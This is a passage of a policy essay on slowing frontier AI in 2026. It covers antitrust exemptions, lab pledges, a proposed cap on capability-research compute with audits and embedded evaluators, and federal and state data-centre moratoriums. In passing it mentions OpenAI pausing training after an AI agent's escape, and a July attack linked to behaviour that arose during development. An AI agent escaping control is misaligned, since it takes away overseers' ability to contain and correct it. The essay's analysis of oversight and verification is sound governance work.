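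AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", implying that the labs wanted to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to slow development together could also use the permission to spend less and charge more. An exemption would be harder to abuse if it covered only named dangers, had an expiry date and required a regulator to review the terms.

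The Justice Department can send companies a letter saying how it is likely to view a plan under antitrust law, but the letter would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. An exemption passed by Congress could protect the labs from federal antitrust suits and let them sign a contract with real penalties, though they would still have to want to sign. An exemption might be enough if most labs see the situation as an assurance game, but if even one important lab sees it as a prisoner's dilemma, that lab can refuse to sign, and only a legal requirement would bind it.

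### Those who would not join

Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example partly supports him, because a lab has good commercial reasons to fix a model that would embarrass it or harm its customers, even without a pact. Those reasons are much weaker when the harm would fall mostly on outsiders, or when the danger comes from the speed of the whole field. Meta's position also affects other labs, because a well-funded lab that keeps going can persuade labs that are more worried to do the same.

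Trump objects to slowing down at all. Three days before he signed the accord, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and at the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Sacks and other technology investors argue that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts part of this argument, since he would limit any slowdown to the length of the American lead. A short slowdown would fit within that limit, so the risk of China catching up is a stronger objection to a long slowdown than to the delays of weeks or months that labs have tried so far.

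Supporters of a ban, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, think the labs' promises are far too weak and want the law to decide instead. The best argument for some legal limit is the low-danger column of the table, where each lab gains by racing even when it knows the others have slowed down. The limit wouldn't have to be a permanent ban, because a fine or a compulsory delay would be enough if a lab lost more from it than it gained by racing. The argument for a ban also rests on the belief that no amount of extra time would make superintelligence safe, so a pacing agreement would only postpone it.

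### What the signatories did next

On September 12, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were just a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

Anthropic has the best answer to him, because it made neither its embedded evaluators nor its training delay conditional on what rivals did.

OpenAI's record is less clear. According to ANI, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, but it is unclear whether outsiders now have the same access at OpenAI. Berkowitz reports that Altman also said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI paused training later in September, but it did so in response to an agent's escape.

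Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, 18 days after Hassabis endorsed the essay. It restricted access at first, but it released another Gemini 4 model in November. Neither Google nor SpaceXAI appears to have announced any delay in training. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and he launched xAI that year.

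## A cap on the compute spent on making models more capable

A lab that will slow down only if its rivals do needs a way to check whether they have. In November, Dean and Larsen proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that labs measure a slowdown by how they use their chips. Each lab would keep its data centres and customers but move much of its compute from capability research to safety work and serving customers. Unlike a training delay, the cap on capability research would also cover the experiments that use most of a lab's research compute.

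### From a log to a published figure

The lab would first record every job it runs in a database, with the number of GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). Each entry would give the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for jobs that generate a model's answers would also show whether those answers are used in training. If an AI agent started a research job, the entry would identify the agent, so the log could also help to check whether the lab is observing a waiting period before it uses a new model in research.

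Chips differ in power, so the lab would next convert its GPU-hours into a common unit, such as the hours an Nvidia H100 would have needed. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by purpose. Dean and Larsen give this example of a lab that is not slowing down:

| Use of compute | What it includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Running models for apps and paying developers | 19% |
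| Customer output used in training | Answers to customers that the lab later trains on | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Programs that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research | Experiments, data generation and training that improve models | 64% |
| Non-capability research | Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime, new racks not yet in use | 7% |

When the lab uses its own models, to write code or run evaluations for example, that use counts as capability or safety work depending on its purpose.

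The lab would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 non-capability projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. If the lab had mislabelled a tenth of this compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it had mislabelled only 2 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent, but each report would include a new sample. Readers could recognise a mislabelled project only if the lab described it accurately.

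Finally, an outside auditor would verify the figures. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish them first in the safety frameworks required by SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and then move them as soon as possible to financial reports or another channel where misreporting carries a serious penalty. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully to protect themselves.

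### From 66 percent to 20 percent

In the example above, capability research and the customer output used in training add up to 66 percent of compute. In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab that is slowing down, that share falls to 20 percent and serving customers rises to 51 percent, leaving 29 percent for everything else, up from 15 percent. If idle chips stayed at 7 percent, safeguards and non-capability research would grow from 8 to 22 percent.

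Suppose the lab has the equivalent of one million H100s, about two-thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2. The cap would move 460,000 of them to other work, or about 155 million chip-hours in each two-week reporting period. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the lab's research would run at √(20/66), or about 55 percent, of its former pace. If all progress slowed to that pace, the lab would gain about 6 fewer points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's six-week delay probably caused a one-time loss of about one point.

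The lab could reduce the loss by keeping its biggest training runs at full size. Final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The same share would be 6.6 percent of this lab's total compute, which fits under the cap. Experiments and other capability work would have to shrink from about 59 to 13 percent of the total, and the lab would find better methods about half as fast. But on the figures used earlier for Anthropic's delay, better methods account for only 40 to 50 percent of the normal gain in capability, so the loss would be 3 to 4 points a year. That is still much more than any lab has given up so far.

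Growth in the lab's total compute would gradually make up for the cut. Once the lab had 3.3 million chips, the 20 percent allowed for capability work would be 660,000 chips, as many as it used before the cap. It would reach 3.3 million in about 10 months if its chips doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, or in about 13 months if they tripled in a year, as OpenAI's compute budget roughly did in 2026. The cap would still slow the lab, because without it 2.2 million of those chips would be used for capability work. With these shares, progress that would have taken 18 months takes about 25 in Gan's model.

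Unlike a percentage cap, a limit on the number of chips would not weaken as a lab's total grew. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on total research compute, and argues that six-month training pauses, token taxes and data-centre bans all have serious drawbacks. A percentage cap could have the same effect if a regulator kept lowering it. To hold capability work at 200,000 chips while the lab's total quadrupled, the regulator would have to cut the cap from 20 to 5 percent.

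AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed an earlier version of the cap, in which labs would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research. The government would adjust these shares according to how capable the models were. The group concedes that most of the extra time gained from a constant percentage comes while models are still fairly weak. It would rather have the time later, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

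A cap of either kind could also make a later speed-up more abrupt. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to a different AI Futures plan, a US-China deal that would pause software progress while the two countries built up compute. If the deal collapsed, all that compute would be available for a much faster race. A lab under a 20 percent cap could likewise more than triple the compute it spends on capabilities by switching chips back. Having to let down many customers would deter it somewhat, but probably not enough if it thought it was about to lose the race.

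Unlike most ways of slowing down, this cap might bring in money. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic earned about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. The margin would probably shrink if a lab sold 2.7 times as much, since it might have to cut prices to find buyers. But OpenAI turned away new Pro subscribers in September because it lacked capacity, so some of the demand already exists.

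### What counts as capability research

Research that serves both safety and capability is the hardest to classify, as it is under Anthropic's 14-day rule. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they have no precise definition and that there are many borderline cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as a lab can't use its non-capability compute to greatly improve its models.

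This strict rule closes an obvious gap, but it could harm the safety work that people most want. Alignment training on a frontier model would have to share the 20 percent with ordinary capability experiments, and a lab under commercial pressure might cut the alignment training first.

The AI Futures Project would handle the overlap by making labs publish their safety research. A lab could still use its safety allowance for capability research, but it would have to fund the work itself and share the results with every competitor. Auditors would only have to check that the lab had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose. But labs might then keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, making those experiments less relevant to the models they sell. The group suggests starting at about 5 percent of compute, a share small enough to do little harm if all of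 it went to capability research, and raising it to 25 percent if the rule works. In its forecasts, it assumes that spending 25 percent of compute on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research.

### Missing compute and the 6 percent error

The log is supposed to cover all the compute a lab uses, including rented chips. It is harder to account for work that other companies do on their own chips but that later helps the lab, such as producing training data. The AI Futures Project would have labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Dean and Larsen would have each report state that the lab is not getting capability work done elsewhere.

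Chips reported as idle also need checking. Every lab has some idle chips, because machines break and new ones take time to install. In the example, 7 percent of the chips are idle. That is 70,000 chips, more than a third of the 200,000 the cap would allow for capability work. Electricity records could help, since working chips draw far more power than idle ones.

Figures can also be false. Executives could lie, employees could stretch a definition to meet a target, or a group of staff could mislead their own leaders. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown if a lab had strong reasons to cheat, but they think additional auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even then.

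The 6 percent figure is their own estimate, and no one has tested it at a lab. If it means 6 percent of total compute, a lab that reported using 20 percent for capability research might be using 26 percent. It would then be working at 63 percent of its former pace instead of 55 percent, so most of the slowdown would remain. But 6 percent of this lab's compute is 60,000 chips, nearly as many as its final training runs would use if it divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024. An audit this accurate could therefore confirm a broad shift away from capability research but miss an important training run.

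Published figures like these would also have shown whether OpenAI's September pause reduced capability research or just rearranged it, because the capability share includes both training runs and experiments.

### Auditors inside the lab

Amodei wants outside experts, known as embedded evaluators, inside every frontier lab, and has called them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the July attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests would be even less useful for checking a compute cap, because they can't show how the lab used its other chips.

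The six METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

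METR has already examined some of the figures an auditor would need. Between August 12 and October 29, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company showed them how much training compute went to each area, according to METR's summary, reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Evaluators with that access could probably tell whether capability research had fallen from two-thirds of compute to a fifth. A change that large would affect most of the company's researchers, and the evaluators could ask them about it. They would find it much harder to tell 20 percent from 26 percent.

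The ban on seeing customer data would make auditing harder, because an auditor has to check that the compute listed as serving customers is used for that. Bills and payments would provide a rough check. The AI Futures Project also points out that an AI auditor could inspect private records and then have its memory wiped. This would protect customers, but everyone would have to trust the AI auditor, and presumably no lab would accept one built by a rival.

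Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. The comparison is fair, though Krell works for a security company. The METR team is supposed to assess the risks of Anthropic's models, and a compute audit every two weeks would add to that work. Automated classification and random samples would make the audit smaller.

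Publication may be a bigger obstacle than access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute information as an example of what the company can't share publicly because it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included the analysis of what might hold research back. That analysis might have helped outsiders judge how much a compute cap would slow Anthropic.

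If evaluators reported only whether a lab had stayed under its cap, the lab could keep the details secret, but the public would have to trust evaluators the lab had chosen. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A law could have a government agency choose the evaluators instead.

### Few takers so far

No frontier lab appears to have adopted the proposal or publicly replied to it. In the essay he published 13 days later, Amodei preferred capability thresholds to a cap on compute, and OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity. But OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, so a second lab may soon have people inside who could check such figures.

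The think tank IFP has proposed giving companies an incentive to move compute and staff out of automated AI research, but only if that research crosses a threshold of severe risk. This would avoid slowing progress too early, but someone would have to notice in time that the research had crossed the threshold, and by then a lab might be improving its models very quickly.

The measurement looks feasible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what outsiders can verify now or in the near future. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments could test the measurements before they enforce any limit. Anthropic could run such a trial with METR without slowing its research, and the results would show whether a 6 percent error is realistic.

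## The federal bill to stop data-centre construction

A cap on capability research works only if auditors can tell what a lab's chips are doing, which is much harder than telling whether a company is putting up a building. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants to halt the construction of AI data centres across the United States until Congress passes broad laws on AI. On March 25, 2026, he introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24.

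### What would stop and what could carry on

Under the bill, a site is an AI data centre if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either uses liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. A gigawatt-scale site is 50 times the 20-megawatt threshold, so the definition would cover every large AI site. It would probably also cover some ordinary cloud data centres and scientific supercomputers. Neighbouring buildings with the same owner count as one site, so a company could not avoid the limit by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

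The bill would ban anyone from starting or continuing "construction or upgrading" at these sites from the day it became law. Work on half-finished data centres would have to stop, so the supply of chips would level off almost at once. Existing data centres could still run at full power, and labs could train any model on them.

The bill does not define "upgrading" either, and much would depend on that word. Its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably be an upgrade. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one looks more like a repair. Labs would have good reason to argue about the cases in between.

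The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on obeying the freeze, but the bill sets no fine. The department would also have to publish a report every three months on each site's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and other matters. The reports would not have to cover the number of chips or the models that labs train on them, though electricity use would give a rough idea of computing capacity.

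The bill would also restrict exports to keep the work from moving abroad. The Commerce Department would have to block shipments of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centres in any country without laws "comparable" to those Congress would have to pass to end the freeze. Probably no country has all of these laws today, so the ban would cover close allies as well as China. An American chipmaker would have almost nowhere to sell chips for large new AI sites.

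### What would end the freeze

The freeze has no end date. Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that:

- the federal government approves AI products before their release, to make sure they are safe and effective;
- workers share in the gains from AI, and public policy prevents AI from displacing them;
- new data centres do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
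- new data centres get no subsidies and create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

At least one of these laws would also have to state that it ended the freeze.

Some of these conditions are nearly impossible to meet if read literally, since almost any large building does some harm to the environment. But a later Congress could repeal the freeze without meeting any of them, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The conditions are better understood as what Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would ask for in exchange for their votes.

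The approval rule covers products before release, but not models that a lab uses only internally. This gap matters more for the pace of AI. Congress could meet every condition and lift the freeze, and a lab could then use an unapproved model to speed up its research in a new data centre.

### Why its supporters want it

The bill explicitly aims to slow AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill opens with ten warnings about AI, nearly all from technology executives. Most concern lost jobs, and only one mentions electricity. The warnings include AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

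At the launch, Ocasio-Cortez put more weight on household costs, accusing technology companies of "jacking up the utility costs of everyday Americans" (*Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). The evidence is mixed. Data centres used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory predicted that this share could double or triple by 2028. But in May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found little evidence that they were affecting electricity rates in most of the country, according to Lightman's *Data center battles started in the states. Now it’s at Congress*. Bills could still rise sharply in places with many data centres.

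Water is another local complaint. A large data centre can use up to five million gallons a day for cooling, according to The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*. Supporters of the bill also want communities to have the final word on what companies build near them. They are concerned about the people AI may replace and about the pay of those who build and run the sites.

Congress could deal with most of these complaints without stopping construction. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a non-binding resolution that would let communities reject projects. The GRID Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in February, would keep new data centres of 20 megawatts or more off the public grid, so their owners would have to supply their own power. A frontier lab could meet that requirement and still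 get its chips, though a little later and at a higher price.

The bill is an unreliable way to slow AI because many of the people who support a freeze want lower utility bills or a quieter neighbourhood, and they could drop their support once they had it. The slowdown would then end whether or not AI had become safer.

### Its chances in Congress

The bill had little support at first. In March most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China", which would still be free to build. The House version began with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A week later, Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, reported that a House committee was about to vote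 on data-centre energy legislation and was not considering a moratorium.

The November elections improved the bill's prospects. Democrats won both chambers, and voters in dozens of towns approved local limits on data centres. Sanders responded, "National data center moratorium now." On November 17, several House Democrats and two newly elected members held a press conference to support the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a national moratorium. His committee is one of two that received the House bill, so the idea could at least get a serious hearing next year.

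Hawley had called for a moratorium six days earlier, in a post listing what Senate Republicans should do before they lost their majority. He was the first Republican senator to do so, according to a Washington Examiner story in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. His spokesperson said the freeze should last until Congress guaranteed "no rate increases". This condition is unrelated to AI safety and would be much easier to meet than those in the Sanders bill. A conservative commentary, Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), accused him of sacrificing long-term growth for short-term political gain.

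The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects someone to propose a similar one but is unsure how far it will get (Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Even if all of them voted with Hawley, they would be three votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and ten short of the 67 needed to override a veto by President Trump, who strongly supports data centres. A federal freeze is therefore very unlikely before the next presidential election, unless Trump changes his mind.

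Polls suggest that voters dislike data centres but do not all want a national halt. The Nation cites a New York Times poll in which 61 percent of voters opposed building AI data centres. Of those opponents, 38 percent (about 23 percent of all voters) wanted a complete ban, while 56 percent preferred limits and regulations. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found that 63 percent would support a moratorium of at least a year. A temporary halt seems far more popular than a permanent one. FOX 2 Detroit's *Future of data centers in question* reports that some Democrats in the incoming majority are now asking for a one-year halt.

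### How much a freeze would slow AI

Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose a lab's training compute normally grows *h*-fold a year and its methods become *m* times as efficient. If the compute stops growing and the methods keep improving, the share of the former pace that remains is

ln *m* / ln(*hm*).

If compute had been growing fivefold and methods improving threefold, a freeze would cut progress to ln 3 / ln 15, or about 41 percent, of its former pace. If methods had been improving sixfold, it would cut progress to ln 6 / ln 30, or about 53 percent. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index would fall from 14 points a year to about 6 or 7. That loss of seven or eight points is larger than the three to six points estimated for a 20 percent cap on capability research.

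But labs could keep their training compute growing for a while by moving chips from other work. In 2024, OpenAI used roughly 7 percent of its compute for final training runs. A lab with the same split could make those runs five times as large by giving them a third of its chips, which would keep it on trend for a year with no new hardware. It could not repeat this the next year, because runs 25 times the original size would need more chips than it had.

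Taking those chips from customers would cost the lab revenue, and taking them from experiments would slow its search for better methods. A rich lab could instead rent chips from other companies. A freeze might therefore take a year or two to affect the strongest models, even though construction would stop on the first day.

Installing newer chips in existing data centres could weaken a freeze for much longer, because more than half of the growth in training compute comes from better chips and longer training runs. If a court or regulator decided that swapping chips was not "upgrading", most of the growth from those two sources could continue. Longer runs would be legal in any case, although a lab can't lengthen them indefinitely.

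Freezing compute could also slow improvement in methods, though nobody knows by how much. The last row of this table illustrates the case where methods improve at half their usual rate.

| Under the freeze | Remaining pace if methods normally improve threefold a year | Remaining pace if they normally improve sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute stops growing and methods improve as before | 41% | 53% |
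| The number of chips stops growing, but better chips and longer runs continue | 71–76% | 77–81% |
| Training compute stops growing and methods improve at half their usual rate | 20% | 26% |

The range from 20 to 81 percent is very wide, and the meaning of "upgrading" accounts for a good part of it.

A freeze of only one year would set labs back by about half a year, a one-time loss of seven to eight points, based on the figures in the first row. The lasting effect could be smaller because companies would hurry to finish sites before the law took effect. If chipmakers also kept producing and stored their unsold chips, labs could install them as soon as the freeze ended.

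Companies could also get around a freeze by building abroad, but the export ban would make that much harder. An American lab could pay for a data centre in the Gulf, for example, but could not legally ship American chips to it unless the host country had passed comparable laws. Most of Nvidia's AI chips are made in Taiwan, so the ban would work only if the Commerce Department applied it to chips that never enter the United States, as existing export controls do in some cases. The ban would not stop Chinese companies from using Chinese chips.

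### Limiting chips or limiting models

Supporters of hardware limits point to AI's physical supply chain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments have significant leverage over frontier AI because it relies so heavily on compute from a very specific supply chain. A government can enforce a building freeze without understanding any model. The freeze also takes effect before a dangerous model exists, whereas testing a finished model happens afterwards.

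The main objection is that compute is a poor guide to danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that some models trained with a lot of compute are of little concern, while some trained with much less could pose significant risks. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a way to update it as methods improve. Both works are about rules for individual models, but the objection is stronger against a freeze on buildings, because a freeze would treat a data centre for medical research the same as one for training the next frontier model.

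Anthropic's own policy framework combines the two kinds of threshold. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic eventually wants to move from compute to capability thresholds because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only about 10²⁴ in two years, and a fixed compute threshold would no longer cover it.

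In his November essay, Amodei preferred capability thresholds to compute caps. He proposed no values for the thresholds and would leave a qualified government agency to set them, according to Diario TI. He wants controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres, so his objection is only to capping compute at home.

Capability thresholds target the danger more accurately, but they depend on measuring capability well, and a lab can't test a model until it has at least partly trained it. If Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody can yet judge models reliably, a regulator could approve a dangerous model by mistake, while a limit on compute would at least have delayed it.

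The two approaches can also be combined. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level appear, but it would do this by limiting compute. The cap that Dean and Larsen propose likewise restricts how labs use their chips, without limiting construction. Either proposal would suit the goal of slowing frontier AI better than a construction freeze, because hospitals and banks could keep adding computers. The freeze is easier to check, and it might be a useful fallback if labs refused to let auditors see how they used their chips.

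In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development itself. A lab could not get round it by moving chips from customers to training. But a regulator would have to decide which systems count as superintelligent and find out what each lab was training, neither of which a construction freeze requires.

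### The labs' response

The moratorium bill quotes several lab leaders to support its case. Hassabis said in 2026 that he would back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too. Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development if other countries also slowed down. In 2025 Musk said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. These remarks show that the leaders take the danger seriously, but they don't show that the leaders would accept a moratorium, because none of the remarks is about data centres and a freeze on American construction would not meet the conditions that Hassabis and Amodei set.

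OpenAI responded to the election on November 5 by promising to pay the full electricity and infrastructure costs of its data centres and publishing new environmental plans. It also asked policymakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds", according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, another Associated Press story. These promises address the complaint about electricity bills and would let construction continue. If they satisfy voters, they will weaken support for a freeze without slowing AI.

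Industry groups have taken a similar position. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, urged Democrats to make campuses of 100 megawatts or more cover the full added cost of their power, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. The Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry, opposes a moratorium, arguing that it would limit internet capacity, eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and cost local governments billions in tax revenue. The coalition has an interest in giving high estimates, but its warning about internet capacity has some basis, because the bill's definition would cover some cloud data centres that have little to do with AI. Existing services would keep running but have less room to grow.

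No reliable total exists for what AI companies have spent against the bill. Lightman reported in May that the industry was "spreading around millions to make its case", but this referred to data-centre policy in general. American Journal News, a partisan site, reported that leading Republican campaign groups had received donations from Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, but it gave no amounts, and companies donate for many reasons. In the midterms, campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to AdImpact, which tracks political advertising. Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one, so much of that money probably paid for criticism of data centres.

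A freeze would hurt some labs more than others. A company that already owned large data centres would keep its capacity while new competitors could not build any, and it could charge more to rent out its chips. Anthropic rents part of the capacity of Musk's SpaceX, so it could have to pay SpaceX more when its lease ended. A lab leader who supports the bill may therefore not be sacrificing much, and opposing it may go against part of the company's commercial interest.

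## State and local limits on data centres

Texas, New York and Oregon have restricted new data centres while the federal bill is pending in Congress. On November 3, voters in dozens of towns and counties also backed limits. The three governors' stated reasons were water, electricity bills and local control, not slowing AI.

| Measure in 2026 | What it stops | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| New York, July | State environmental permits for sites over 50 megawatts | Up to one year |
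| Texas, August | New connections to the main state grid | Until regulators finish an audit, due by the end of 2026 |
| Texas, later | State air permits for data centres, on or off the grid | Probably until mid-December |
| Oregon, September | Sales and leases of state land | Until July 1, 2027 |
| Oregon, October | Air and water pollution permits for new or expanding sites | Until July 2027 |

### Texas

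Texas matters most because a quarter of the planned US build-out of AI infrastructure is due to go there, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On August 3 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told regulators not to connect new data centres to the grid until they had audited the projects. More than 1,800 projects, about 90 percent of them data centres, were waiting to connect. Together they had requested 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand (*Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*, WTOP, 2026). Much of that queue is probably speculative, since the Texas Tribune could identify only 248 planned data centres in the state.

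The audit asks each developer about ownership, tax breaks, power, water and the effect on neighbours, and firms that want a connection now have to answer. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that regulators had already sent 377 data-centre firms a survey on water and power, and only 28 replied.

The pause applies to the queue for large power users, which in Texas generally means 75 megawatts or more. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres could face delays and that many other projects are not covered. El Paso is outside the main grid, and a site with its own power plant doesn't need a connection. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle", meaning all talk and no action.

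Abbott later closed part of this gap by telling the state's environmental regulator not to issue permits for data-centre projects. The law firm Bracewell says the order applies whether or not a project is in the grid queue, and expects it to last until mid-December, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). La Razón's *Centros de datos en Texas enfrentan futuro incierto tras victoria demócrata* (2026) describes it as a temporary ban on air-quality permits. Gas-fired power plants need these permits, so this less publicised order may do more to stop large sites than the grid pause.

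Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott in November, has promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes laws to protect Texans. She wants developers to hire licensed union labour and stop using non-disclosure agreements, and she wants communities to have "a seat at the table", as she told CNN two days after the election (Pitas and Acharya, in *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens*). The legislature could meet all of these demands in its 2027 session without slowing AI. The ban on new approvals that she proposed in July would not affect sites already under construction, and neither did Abbott's pause. A photograph in Bickerton's article shows work under way on August 26 at the Stargate site in Abilene, part of OpenAI's data-centre programme.

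### New York and Oregon

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on large data centres on July 14. It exempts hospitals, research centres and education facilities, and gives the state time to write rules on utility bills and the environment, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). On the same day she announced a new office that would begin by regulating advanced AI, including by creating a way for developers to report safety incidents. New York is therefore addressing AI risk separately from its limits on data centres.

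In June the state legislature had passed a stricter bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts. It would also make permanent changes, such as a separate utility rate for data centres and a requirement that they use 90 percent renewable energy by 2040 (BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026)). Hochul has until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or ask for amendments. The most prominent project her order is likely to delay is a 500-megawatt site in Genesee County, in western New York.

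Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, said she had no legal authority to impose a statewide moratorium, so in September she stopped deals for state land, and in October she told regulators to issue no air or water pollution permits to data centres. Most large data centres can't be built without these permits, according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). The October order also covers expansions, which companies could otherwise use to get round a ban on new sites. Amazon, which has more than a dozen very large data centres in the state, said Oregon could lose thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in investment because of the order.

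Kotek wants the pause to last until the legislature has had time to act in 2027. Four Democratic lawmakers plan to propose a three-year moratorium on new large data centres. They cite energy and water demand, lost farmland, tax fairness, community benefits and the industry's secrecy (Jefferson Public Radio's *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon* (2026)).

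### The local votes of November 3

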